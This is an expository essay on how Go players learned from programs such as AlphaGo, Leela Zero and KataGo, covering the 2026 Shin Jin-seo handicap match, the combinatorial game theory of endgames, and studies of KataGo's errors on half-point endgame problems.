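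The tests make it unlikely that players only recite whole openings. The results fit better with the view from the forum discussion that professionals have learned many local shapes and judge particular positions more accurately. Playing better in unfamiliar positions requires some ability to generalise, but not a principle the player can state. KataGo's policy network picks good moves in new positions without any rules expressed in words. A professional who has studied thousands of examples may similarly develop a feel for good moves.

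### Leela Zero and the analysis screen

Players got access to superhuman programs in two steps. From March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's games, which showed the moves but not the alternatives. The open-source Leela Zero was released in October 2017, and players could eventually use a strong program to analyze any position. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) tried to find out which step had mattered more.

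One study used Leela Zero to score 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The average move was 3.5 percentage points of win rate worse than Leela Zero's choice, but the median move was only 1.7 points worse, so a minority of poor moves raised the average. The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero was released.

The gains were limited to each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of a game. Between their 51st and 140th moves, professionals did no better than they had before AlphaGo. They had plenty of room to improve, since the average loss was largest between each player's 31st and 60th moves. The researchers suggest that middle-game positions are too complex and vary too much between games for players to carry lessons over. The lack of improvement in the middle game is evidence against a broad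 improvement in understanding, because a new general principle about fighting, for example, should help there as well as in the opening.

To test whether access to the programs caused the change, Shin, Kim and Kim used South Korea's military service, in which men serve for 18 to 24 months. Players in the army spent most of their time on base, without a computer powerful enough to run the programs. Players with access improved in most months after Leela Zero's release. Those who had gone at least six months without access improved significantly in only one month, April 2018.

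The comparison supports the idea that access to the software mattered, but soldiers also had less contact with other professionals and could play in at most one tournament a month. With so few games, a real improvement among them would have been hard to detect.

The timing is also less clear than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero appeared in the same month as Leela Zero, and DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, with its hundreds of thousands of evaluations, two months later. Leela Zero then kept improving for several years. Using Leela Zero to judge moves is another problem, because players who trained with it would have picked up its preferences in the same period. The later study partly avoids that overlap by scoring moves with KataGo, but it treats 2016 and 2017 as a single transition and can't separate AlphaGo's effect from Leela Zero's.

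Shin, Kim and Kim attribute the difference to Leela Zero letting players see its reasoning. But the players saw only its outputs, namely candidate moves, their win rates and the expected continuations. These didn't show why one continuation was better than another. Choi and colleagues likewise describe such programs as giving feedback on whether a choice is good, but not on why.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that players improved because they could see the programs' reasoning. He looked at Reddit forums for players who use Lizzie, which displays Leela Zero's analysis on a board, and got the impression that they mostly look for moves where the win rate suddenly drops, so they can work on their biggest mistakes. He suggests that players improved by absorbing huge numbers of examples, and that their earlier reliance on explainable rules may have held them back. He compares them to young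 chess grandmasters who got strong by playing online speed chess for ten or more hours a day.

On this account, players improved partly because they stopped insisting on explanations. Choi's finding that players mainly cut out large errors fits this account, since the software shows such errors as a sudden drop in the win rate. But Karlsson's direct evidence is thin. He also misreports one of the PNAS results, saying that moves players could have memorised account for 40% of the improvement. The 40% is the share of all human moves that matched KataGo's choice.

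A mid-level amateur dan player who read Karlsson's essay objected that casual players on Reddit aren't representative of professionals, and pointed to Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who analyses games on his video streams. Redmond often explores the program's variations in depth and relates them to similar positions he knows.

The reader also described how this kind of study works. Suppose the program recommends move X, but the player thinks the opponent can refute it with Y. In the program's predicted line, the opponent plays Z instead and accepts a small loss. The player enters X and Y anyway, and the program's continuation shows that Y fails because of one particular stone nearby. In similar positions later, the player knows to look for that stone.

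By the end, the player has a reason that could apply to other games. The program supplied the evaluations, but the player chose which move to question and worked out which stone made the difference. This works only for someone strong enough to understand the answers. The reader points out that it is also compatible with Karlsson's view, because exploring variations exposes a player to many examples.

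### More complicated positions

Researchers can also look for change in the kinds of positions players now create. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of "tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another.

They start with KataGo's ownership map, which gives every point a number between −1 for certain White territory and +1 for certain Black territory. They treat the board as a network. Its nodes are the groups of connected stones and the empty zones whose ownership is still in doubt. To see how the nodes are related, they place an extra stone on a random empty point and record how much the predicted ownership changes around each node. They do this five times per position. If two nodes tend to change together, the researchers draw a link between them, with strength

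$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

Here d is the distance between the two nodes, and L₀ sets how quickly links weaken with distance. Δ is the change in ownership at each node, and the bar means an average over the five trials. E adjusts for the liberties of the groups and the size of the zones.

The tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many nodes are strongly linked at once. For example, four nodes have a tension of *w* if they form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength *w*, and 3*w* if all four are linked to one another at that strength. High tension means that a move in one part of the board can affect many other parts.

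Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. They chose tournaments with long thinking times to limit the effect of hurried moves. Average tension was fairly stable until 2007, began rising around 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since settled at a higher level than before the rise.

The title credits AI with the change, but the timing makes this doubtful for the early part of the rise. The researchers point out that programs such as Crazy Stone had recently introduced a new search method. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and no program beat a professional on even terms on a full-sized board until 2015. It seems more likely that professional play was already changing for other reasons and that the strong programs sped up the change. Xela's remark that players had begun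 moving towards more flexible shapes in the 1990s fits this explanation.

Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have more tension than random play, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, and tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues also measured the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, to distinguish skilled complexity from clumsy fighting. By these measures, modern professionals are close to strong programs and far from beginners.

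Professionals now resemble the programs only in part. Their play has moved closer to the programs' mainly because their games contain more captures. But compared with professionals before 2016, they play slightly nearer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often, while programs in computer tournaments play farther from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often.

The paper's error rates better show how well people cope. In games where both sides still had a realistic chance of winning, professionals after 2016 lost at least three points on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for the tournament programs. The professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle game and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190, perhaps partly because they were tired or short of time.

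These figures cover only professionals after 2016. They show that players now get into complicated positions more often, but not that they handle them better than earlier generations did. KataGo supplies the ownership map and the error scores. The researchers compared its ownership estimates with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found broad agreement, but they acknowledge that KataGo's error scores may favour programs built like it.

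Cerioli and colleagues also cite research showing that professional openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then stabilised, and that players have converged on fewer patterns. The burst of novelty may therefore reflect players replacing one set of standard openings with another.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the Korea Baduk Association, which governs Go in South Korea, arranged a three-game match in Seoul between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The match marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Shin started each game with two handicap stones. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said beforehand that beating a program in an even game was currently impossible.

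The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could calculate about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds and that the two stones were worth roughly 18 points.

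Shin Jin-seo lost the first game on 17 July. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he struggled against an unfamiliar approach to one of his corners, then miscalculated in the lower right and lost the rest of his lead. He resigned after 245 moves.

Two days later, he won by 4.5 points. Early in the game, KataGo invaded a corner at the 3-3 point, and he steered the play into a long joseki that professionals had learned from the programs. The sequence settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. He chose the more complicated version because it left KataGo less room to catch up.

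Later he cut through a large white group in the centre, although he had said before the match that he would avoid fighting. He said afterwards that he had checked the clock first and would not have cut without time to spare. His estimated chance of winning dipped to 89% at one point, but he kept his lead.

He won the third game on 21 July by 11.5 points. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He concentrated on securing territory and mostly avoided complicated fights.

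Three games are too few to measure Shin Jin-seo's strength against KataGo. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about one time in five. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice games with a two-stone handicap, which is a reason to think the result overstates his strength. He told reporters he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at that handicap.

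The match also can't be used to measure how much humans have improved since 2016, because no leading player took a two-stone handicap against a program this strong then. The human player also spent months preparing for KataGo, so the result partly reflects what he learned about that program in particular. For example, he noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A weaker program that gambled more might have been harder to beat in a handicap game.

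The second game does show how a player can combine memory with understanding. He accurately followed a long joseki that came from the programs, but he had his own reason for playing it, which was to shrink the part of the board where KataGo could outplay him. Other players could use this clear principle in handicap games, but it concerns how to protect a lead against a stronger opponent.

### Playing without the reasons

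Professionals have faced unexplained moves since the first AlphaGo match. Lee Sedol said afterwards that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Shin, Kim and Kim describe how players then met to discuss the purpose of AlphaGo's moves, but could only guess. Current software at least shows players what the program would do next.

A program's reputation can affect how people play even when they don't know the reasons for its moves. 羊城晚报 reports that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent will almost certainly assume it has an answer ready. Under that pressure, strong players tend to avoid fights and protect their handicap lead.

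Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the 2026 match, attributes human players' progress to constant training with the programs. He told The Korea Times that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without the last ten years of learning. His estimate is about playing strength, and he didn't claim that the programs had given players new explanations.

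## What does mathematics already know about the Go endgame?

The studies of professional play had to use a program to judge moves, because nobody can prove which opening move is best. Late in the game, such a proof is often possible. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe set out the method in *Mathematical Go: Chilling Gets the Last Point* (1994), more than twenty years before AlphaGo. A person who has learned their theory can often work out the best move on paper with very little reading ahead.

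### Why choosing the area is the hard part

Towards the end of a game, most stones belong to groups that the opponent can't capture. These safe groups act as walls between small areas of empty points and unsettled stones, and a move in one area can't change who gets the points in another. *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) works through a position with seven such areas.

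A good player can usually calculate the possible moves and replies in one small area. But the players take turns on the board as a whole, so either player may make several moves in a row in one area if the other plays elsewhere. Each turn, a player has to weigh the points available in one area against the chance to move first in another. According to Müller and Gasser, even professionals can't always work out how the areas affect one another.

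Reading the whole board at once quickly becomes impossible. *Mathematical Go* (2005), a computer scientist's draft introduction to Berlekamp and Wolfe's book, gives an example with 100 legal moves per turn, where looking ten moves ahead means examining about 10 billion positions, even with the usual shortcuts. Splitting the board into five equal areas and reading each separately reduces the total to 16 million, but this helps only if the results can be combined. Exhaustive proofs show the same growth. Even on a 5 by 5 board, *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) needed more than a billion steps to settle each White reply, other than a pass, to Black's opening move in the center.

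### Sums, means and temperatures

Combinatorial game theory, which the mathematician John Conway set out in 1976, describes a position by listing the positions each player could move to, with Black's options on the left and White's on the right. A settled area is written as a number, positive for Black's points and negative for White's. In the position {5 | 1}, Black gets five points if Black moves first and one point if White does.

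Two areas side by side form a sum. The player to move picks one of them, moves there and leaves the other alone:

$$G+H=\{G^L+H,\;G+H^L \mid G^R+H,\;G+H^R\}$$

Here $G^L$ is any position Black can reach from G in one move, and $G^R$ is any position White can reach.

To compare areas, suppose that players must pay the opponent a fee of t points for every move. In an area {a | b}, where a is larger than b and one move settles everything, Black ends up with a − t after moving first and b + t after White moves first. The two results are equal when

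$$t=\frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad a-t=b+t=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

That fee is the area's temperature, which measures how much a move there is worth. The equal result is its mean value. For {5 | 1} the temperature is 2 and the mean is 3. With ten copies of {5 | 1}, the players would take five each and Black would get 30 points, or three per copy.

*The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) treats the mean as a fair price for the right to play Black in an area, and the temperature as a fair price for the next move. Berlekamp tried this out in an auction where two players bid for one side of a small Go position. Their bids of $2.25 and $1.75 averaged $2, close to the calculated mean of 2 1/32.

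If a move leaves another unsettled position, we can use that position's mean in place of a final score, provided that its temperature is lower than that of the position we are valuing. In {7 | {4 | 0}}, White's move leaves {4 | 0}, which has a mean of 2 and a temperature of 2. The whole area therefore has a mean of (7 + 2)/2, or 4½, and a temperature of (7 − 2)/2, or 2½.

The obvious strategy is to play in the hottest area first. When every area is of the simple form {a | b}, this is always right. With {5 | 1} and {4 | 2} on the board, Black gets 5 + 2 = 7 points by starting in the hotter area and only 4 + 1 = 5 by starting in the other. But the rule can fail when moves have follow-ups. Suppose the last two areas are {7 | {4 | 0}} and {4 | 0}, with Black to move:

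- If Black takes the hotter area for seven points, White reduces the other to nothing, and Black has seven in all.
- If Black takes the cooler area for four points, White has to play in the hotter one and leaves {4 | 0}. Black takes that too, for a total of eight.

In the better line, Black also makes the last valuable move. Such a move matters most when the opponent has nothing of similar size left to play. If there are many other moves and their sizes fall gradually, the opponent takes the next one and the gain is small, so playing in the hottest area is usually right.

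Berlekamp gives a rule for deciding when to answer the opponent. If the opponent's last move has made an area hotter than the current fee, the player replies there. Otherwise, they play in the hottest area, as long as a move there is worth the fee. Berlekamp proves that a player who follows this rule does at least as well as the mean. The proof only covers a version of the game where players actually pay the fees, so in ordinary Go the rule is a good guide but has no such guarantee.

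### Corridors and chilling

The clearest example is a dead-end corridor, a row of *n* empty points between safe black stones, closed at one end and with a safe white stone at the open end. Under territory scoring, if Black plays on the point next to the white stone, Black closes the corridor and keeps the other *n* − 1 points. If White plays there instead, the corridor becomes one point shorter. When only one empty point is left, neither side can gain anything from it, so the calculation can ignore it.

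A corridor of length 2 is therefore {1 | 0}, with a mean and a temperature of ½. A corridor of length 3 is {2 | {1 | 0}}. White's push leaves a corridor of length 2, worth half a point on average, so the mean is (2 + ½)/2, or 1¼, and the temperature is (2 − ½)/2, or ¾. Length 4 gives a mean of 2⅛ and a temperature of ⅞. The temperature keeps rising with length but never reaches one point. Amateurs working through the book in a forum thread, *Book Club*, arrived at the same move values by tracking how each move changes the expected territory.

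Berlekamp and Wolfe's main tool, chilling, charges a fee of exactly one point per move. It is a case of cooling, which applies a fee *t* throughout a position and all its follow-ups:

$$G_t=\{G^L_t-t \mid G^R_t+t\}$$

This formula applies until the fee *t* reaches the temperature. For higher fees, the cooled value stays at the mean. *Foundations of Temperature Theory* (Bando, Ken and Morikawa, 2020) gives careful proofs that every game without loops has a temperature, and that cooling a sum gives the same result as cooling each part and adding the results. A player can therefore value the areas one at a time.

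Chilling turns the corridor of length 2 into {1 − 1 | 0 + 1}, which is {0 | 1}. Moving now leaves either player worse off, so neither wants to go first. Conway's theory values such positions by counting spare moves, as in a game where a player who can't move loses. A value of 1 means Black has one spare move, and −1 means White has one. When two copies of {0 | 1} are combined with one spare move for White, whoever starts runs out of moves first. The two copies therefore balance White's spare move, so each is worth half a move to Black.

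More generally, if the number on the left is smaller than the one on the right, the position is worth the simplest number between them. A whole number is simplest, and after that the fraction with the smallest power of two as its denominator. The corridor of length 3 chills to {2 − 1 | ½ + 1}, or {1 | 1½}, which gives 1¼. For a corridor of *n* points the chilled value is

$$n-2+\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

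The forum post *Like Cheating on an Exam* lists the same values: ½, 1¼, 2⅛ and so on. They match the means because every corridor has a temperature below one point.

When a board has two corridors of length 2 and one of length 3, their chilled values add up to ½ + ½ + 1¼ = 2¼. The players can't share a quarter of a point, and *Mathematical Go* explains that the player to move rounds the fraction in his own favour. Black should therefore get three points when moving first and two when White does. The example is small enough to check every line of play. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the points Black secures at each step.

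| First move | What follows | Black's total |
|---|---|---|
| Black closes the long corridor (2) | White pushes into a short one (0), Black closes the other (1) | 3 |
| Black closes a short corridor (1) | White pushes into the long one, leaving two of length 2; Black closes one (1), White pushes into the other (0) | 2 |
| Black closes a short corridor (1) | White pushes into the other short one (0), Black closes the long one (2) | 3 |
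| White pushes into the long corridor, leaving three of length 2 | Black closes one (1), White pushes into another (0), Black closes the last (1) | 2 |
| White pushes into a short corridor (0) | Black closes the long one (2), White pushes into the other short one (0) | 2 |
| White pushes into a short corridor (0) | Black closes the other short one (1), White pushes into the long one, Black closes what is left (1) | 2 |

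If Black starts in a short corridor, White can hold Black to two points. Black must therefore start in the long corridor, while White can start anywhere.

The mistake is easy to make because moving first gains exactly one point in either corridor when it is played alone. In the long corridor, Black gets two points by moving first and one by moving second. In the short corridor, Black gets one point by moving first and none by moving second. The choice matters only when the corridors are played together, because White's push into the long one leaves another corridor worth playing in.

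Some areas don't chill to ordinary numbers. Two examples are {2 | 0} and {3 | {2 | 0}}, which can arise when White pushes down a corridor towards a trapped white stone. Both have a temperature of exactly one point, but the order in which Black plays them matters. If Black starts with {2 | 0}, White plays in the other area and turns it into a second {2 | 0}, which Black also takes, for a total of four points. If Black starts with {3 | {2 | 0}}, White takes the other area and Black gets only three points.

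After chilling, these areas are worth 1 and 2, each plus an infinitesimal (an amount smaller than any positive fraction). *A Note On Go Endgame And Nonstandard Analysis* (2009) reports that Berlekamp and Wolfe showed that ordinary numbers aren't precise enough even for very simple endgames. Here, the means and temperatures give no reason to prefer either area, and only the infinitesimals identify the right one. Choosing it gains the player the point that the book's subtitle refers to.

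### Does a theory of spare moves apply to points?

Go players count points rather than the spare moves that are counted in the theory. Stewart (2012) argues in *Mathematical Go: Revisited* that Berlekamp and Wolfe therefore used the wrong definitions, and that their methods work in Go only by coincidence.

Stewart's objection concerns positions with a value of zero. In a game where the last player to move wins, adding such a position to another never changes who wins. Stewart adds one to a scoring game in which Black is one point ahead and has no move, while White has a move that would put White two points ahead. If it is Black's turn, this game by itself ends at once and Black wins. With the extra position on the board, Black has to move there and White then makes the winning move, so adding the supposed zero has changed the result.

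The example is sound, but no Go position has this form, as Stewart himself says. Players may pass, and the game continues until both do, so White would get a turn in any case. Stewart argues that Go positions form a group when considered only among themselves, which means that players can add them and cancel them against their opposites. He discusses ko only as a subject for further research.

*Combinatorial Game Theory, Well-Tempered Scoring Games, and a Knot Game* (Johnson, 2018) explains why the translation from points to moves works. The translation replaces each final score with that number of spare moves, which don't exist in the real game. But spare moves count as numbers in the theory, and a theorem called number avoidance states that when a number is added to a game that isn't a number, the player to move does best to play in that game. The players can therefore leave the spare moves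 until everything else is settled.

A few unsettled Go positions are numbers, so Johnson proves a slightly stronger version that covers them. It fails for a position such as {0 | 4}, where each player would lose by moving. In Go, both players would leave that area alone and score it as it stands.

The property that makes Go suitable was also known long before Stewart's paper. In the 1950s John Milnor studied scoring games in which, according to *INFLUENCE* (2020), each player always prefers moving to missing a turn. *When waiting moves you in scoring combinatorial games* (2015) notes that these games form a group and resemble games that the last mover wins. Stewart is right that the methods don't carry over to every scoring game, and he gives one where they fail, but they work for Go because it has the property Milnor studied. The corridor table doesn't depend on spare moves, and its results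 agree with the theory.

### Programs, problems and a professional game

Müller and Gasser built the theory into Explorer, a Go program. It first finds the safe groups with an extended version of Benson's algorithm and treats whatever remains between them as endgame areas. For each area it builds a tree of possible moves, including several in a row by the same player, and counts the score at the end of every branch. Then it converts the trees into game values, chills them, adds them up and chooses a move that keeps the best total.

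In their example with seven areas, one is a corridor of length 2 and three are corridors of length 3 with the colours reversed. Without chilling, the full sum takes several hundred characters to write. Explorer plays endgames of this type perfectly. It also checked the 103 values that Wolfe calculated for small enclosed positions in his 1991 dissertation, and matched them exactly wherever ko made no difference.

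Explorer didn't need to be strong at the rest of the game to do this. *Combinatorial Analysis of Go Endgame Positions* (McMillen, 2010) reports that an intermediate or advanced amateur could still beat the best programs of the time, even though the theory had been used to solve endgame problems that top professionals had failed to solve.

Berlekamp and Kim (1996), in *Where Is the "Thousand-Dollar Ko"?*, describe an endgame problem that no contestant in a competition solved. More than 20 small regions fill the board, and White moves first. They conclude that White wins one version by one point, and that Black wins by one point if two stones are added. They worked this out without a computer and with very little reading ahead.

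The solution is not simply to play the largest move each time. On move 7, White has to choose a nominally smaller move because it removes two of Black's potential ko threats. Black later starts a ko that White has enough threats to win, but White does better by letting Black win it. Another ko, which is hard to see in the starting position, decides the game. The problem was composed to demonstrate the theory, so it is weak evidence of how often such situations arise in ordinary play.

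In April 1998, Jiang Zhujiu and Rui Naiwei, both 9-dan professionals, played a game with a stack of coupons worth from 20 points down to half a point. Instead of placing a stone, a player could take the top coupon, so its value always showed what a move elsewhere was worth. In *Go Thermography*, Spight (2002) analysed the game from the point where the top coupon was worth four points.

He used thermographs, which plot the local result for every possible fee. One line shows the result if Black starts and the other shows the result if White starts. The point where they meet gives the area's temperature and mean. The slope of each line shows whether the player who starts also makes the last move in the area, so a thermograph gives exact meanings to *sente* and *gote*.

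In {3 | {2 | −2}}, for example, White's move threatens to take another four points. Black will answer unless a move elsewhere is worth more than two. The answer leaves Black with two points and White free to play elsewhere, so White's move is *sente*, and the area has a mean of 2 and a temperature of 1. Spight points out that Go players' traditional counting methods give the same means and temperatures as the theory, and that thermographs also show how the best play changes with the value of moves elsewhere.

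According to his analysis, Rui, playing White, should have won by 2½ points, but she lost by half a point. She had taken the four-point coupon when a move in the lower left was worth about five. For a long time both players overlooked a move on the right side worth 3½. When Rui finally played there, she chose the wrong move and lost two points, which was enough to lose her the game. She found the better move in the discussion afterwards.

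Spight doesn't claim to have proved all of this. The areas were too large to search completely, even with a computer program that held more than 20,000 positions from the top of the board alone. He relied on Jiang and Rui to help find the main lines. His analysis combines exact methods with expert judgement, unlike the corridor calculation, which is complete.

### Where the theory stops

Ko is the main obstacle because it creates loops, while the standard theory needs every line of play to end. Explorer avoids the loops by calculating a position twice, once as if Black won every ko and once as if White did. If the answers agree, the ko doesn't matter, and otherwise the true value lies between them. For the most complicated ko position in Wolfe's collection, the two mean values are only 1/32 of a point apart.

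Berlekamp's method names one player in each area who can win the ko there. It works for many single kos but doesn't cover kos within the same area that depend on one another. Spight adds that researchers were still studying positions where neither player is sure to win the ko.

The areas must also be independent. Müller and Gasser show a position with three areas that look separate, but some white stones between the areas die if Black gets every move in all three. A program can ignore such a weak link, but its answer may then be wrong. Berlekamp and Kim had to check by hand five simplifying assumptions in their problem, four of them about neighbouring regions that affected each other slightly.

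Larger areas soon become too big to calculate. Müller and Gasser estimate that an area of *n* empty points allows about 2ⁿ × *n*! sequences of moves, which is 3.7 billion for ten points. Many sequences lead to the same arrangement of stones, and ten points have at most 59,049 arrangements, so a program can save most of the work by recognising repeats. But 20 points have up to about 3.5 billion arrangements.

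Combining the areas can be difficult even when each is tiny. Wolfe cites a proof that finding the best play in sums of games as small as {a | {b | c}} is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of games grows. The proof uses scores too large for Go positions of reasonable size. Combining corridors avoids this difficulty because their chilled values are ordinary numbers.

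In the opening and most of the middle game, few walls are safe and the fights affect one another, so the board doesn't divide into independent parts whose values can be added. A player can't use chilling to judge an early 3-3 invasion, for example. The exact results cover only the end of the game, where researchers can use them to test KataGo without relying on another program's evaluations.

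## Do Go programs play the endgame as the mathematics prescribes?

A program can match endgame theory in three ways. It can choose a move that the theory proves best, give the exact final score, or compute something like an area's mean value or temperature as an intermediate step. None of these guarantees the others. For example, reading out every line in a tiny position finds the best move without valuing any area separately. A program that ranks the areas almost correctly can still lose a game that depends on a difference of 1/32 of a point.

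### Moves that lose points but not games

AlphaGo's slack endgame moves follow from maximising the win rate alone, so they don't show that it misunderstood the endgame. Suppose White leads by ten points and has two candidate moves. One gains a point and has an estimated win rate of 99.5%, while the other loses two points and has an estimated win rate of 99.6%. A program that maximises its win rate plays the second move. If the estimates are equal, it may play either.

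Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say this "safe play" starts at a win rate of roughly 98%, and they treat such play as one sign of cheating. In one online game, they suspected White of copying a program. White's moves were almost perfect until the win rate reached 98% at move 86. After that they were less exact, but the win rate didn't change. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also evaluate positions by win rate alone, according to *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), so the same explanation applies to their slack moves.

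Such moves show what a program maximises. They would be evidence that it can't find better moves only if it also made them when the lost points decided the game.

Wu gave KataGo's search a second goal, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. The search maximises the expected value of

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

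Here *x* is the final score difference, sign(*x*) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *b* is the width of the board. The second term rewards points by comparing the score with *x*₀, the score the network predicted when the search began. In the 19-day training run that Wu describes, *c* was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

With the later setting on a full-sized board, one extra point near the predicted score adds about 0.013 to *u*. Raising the win rate by one percentage point adds 0.02, so a point on the board is worth about two thirds of a percentage point of win rate. If two moves are equally sure to win, KataGo takes the one that scores more, but it will give up a point for a win that looks one percentage point safer. So even a KataGo move that loses a point in a won game doesn't prove that the program misjudged the endgame.

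### Puzzles decided by half a point

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on positions where a one-point mistake loses the game. The paper started with 22 endgame problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book. White moves first in each and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so a program playing White must not lose a point, even if it maximises only its win rate.

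Such positions are hard for people too. Husna (2024) recounts in *Analyzing KataGo*, the master's thesis behind the paper, that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from an endgame he had set up, then swapped colours and won again from the same position.

To label the best moves, the researchers used an exact solver Müller had developed. Like his earlier program Explorer, it values each area separately and then combines the results, and it can handle solutions more than 60 moves long. It needs walls that it can prove safe, so Müller had redrawn the 22 problems with clearer walls between the areas, without changing the areas' values. The researchers tested KataGo on both the original and the redrawn versions.

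The researchers generated more positions by having the solver play perfect games. Nine of the redrawn problems produced 126 positions this way. Another problem, C.11, has 29 separate areas. The researchers turned some of these into settled territory to make 21 simpler problems, which produced another 371 positions when played out. Husna used Japanese rules throughout and set the komi for each position so that White would win by half a point with perfect play.

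The study compared two KataGo networks. The strong one has 18 blocks of 384 channels and was among the best available in October 2022. The weak one has 6 blocks of 96 channels. In Wu's 19-day run, the best network of that size played like a strong amateur with 1,600 tries per move. The table shows how often each network chose one of the solver's optimal moves, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 tries | Strong, 100 tries |
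|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| 22 redrawn problems | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| 371 from parts of C.11 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

On the original problems, the strong network alone was wrong about two times in five. Adding a short search reduced the error rate to about one in four. The results on the two larger sets are less impressive than they look, because many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have only one or two. The larger sets also come from just ten problems, so many of their positions are nearly alike, and the positions get easier as the areas fill up.

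The strong network did better everywhere, but it is larger as well as better trained, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from training. Even with a search of 102,400 tries per move, the weak network solved only about 60% of the original and redrawn problems, roughly what the strong network solved without any search.

As search increased, the strong network's results first improved and then got worse. Husna and Müller suspect that in several positions it finds a correct move largely by chance. The decline is weak evidence, since one changed answer among 22 problems shifts the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. The problems that remained unsolved after a search a thousand times larger are stronger evidence.

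Search was more effective in a similar study of chess. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, compared the open-source program Leela Chess Zero with databases of perfect play. They used distance to checkmate as a rough measure of a position's difficulty, and a small search removed all errors below a difficulty of 35. A Go endgame with many separate areas is probably harder to search because the areas can be played in so many orders. The 29 areas of C.11 allow more than 10³⁰ orders, and the one-point difference between a good order and a bad one may not show up until near the end.

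The strong network also played full games against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, and won 109 of them as White. The solver won all 120 as White. Husna's thesis lists 100 tries per move for KataGo in these games, while the later paper lists 500. A success rate of 90.8% in whole games is compatible with 98.3% on single moves, because White often has to make several exact moves in a row. KataGo won all 333 games that started from parts of C.11.

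### The puzzle that KataGo can't solve

In the original version of problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. Haque and colleagues report that the strong network gives K1 a policy probability of 10%, while three losing moves get 35%, 17% and 11%. Even when it searched with about 200,000 tries, KataGo switched among the three losing moves, J13, E5 and F11, and never chose K1. Its estimate for K1 rose for a while and then fell again. After 25,600 tries, almost all further tries went to F11.

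KataGo's estimated win rate for White stayed at around 30% to 34%, although White can force a win. In the redrawn version of C.11, KataGo makes the opposite error and rates several losing moves as likely wins. It finds a winning move at moderate search depths, then switches to a losing one. In both positions, winning and losing moves get similar estimates, so the estimates do little to guide the search.

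Husna and Müller found that KataGo made mistakes particularly in positions with long corridors, and that it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. In theory, long corridors are hard to rank because their temperatures are so close. A corridor of length 5 has a temperature of 15/16, and one of length 6 has a temperature of 31/32. A network has to learn that small difference precisely, even though choosing wrongly can lose a whole point. This explanation fits the errors but doesn't establish what the network computes, and Husna and Müller say they don't fully understand why KataGo struggles.

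They also tested whether KataGo preferred the move that the theory ranks highest. The solver measures a move's incentive, which is how much the move improves the position. If one incentive is greater than all the others, a move with that incentive is always best, though other moves may lead to the same final score. For example, with two corridors of length 2 and one of length 3, White can start in any of them without losing a point, but pushing into the longest corridor has the highest incentive.

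In 345 positions from parts of C.11 with a single best incentive, the strong network with 100 tries always kept the best possible score, but it chose the move with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. A player who followed the theory's ranking would have chosen that move every time. KataGo's win rate and score term don't distinguish between moves that lead to the same result, so neither favors the move with the best incentive over another that keeps the same score. KataGo therefore doesn't consistently play by the theory's ranking, but this result doesn't establish whether the network contains that ranking.

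All these puzzles are unusual positions, composed or derived from composed ones, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary games. The scoring rules used in training may also matter. Wu's 19-day run used area scoring, where the final margin usually changes in steps of two points and some moves that lose one point under Japanese rules lose nothing. The strong network is from a later run, and Husna and Müller don't report how much of its training used territory scoring.

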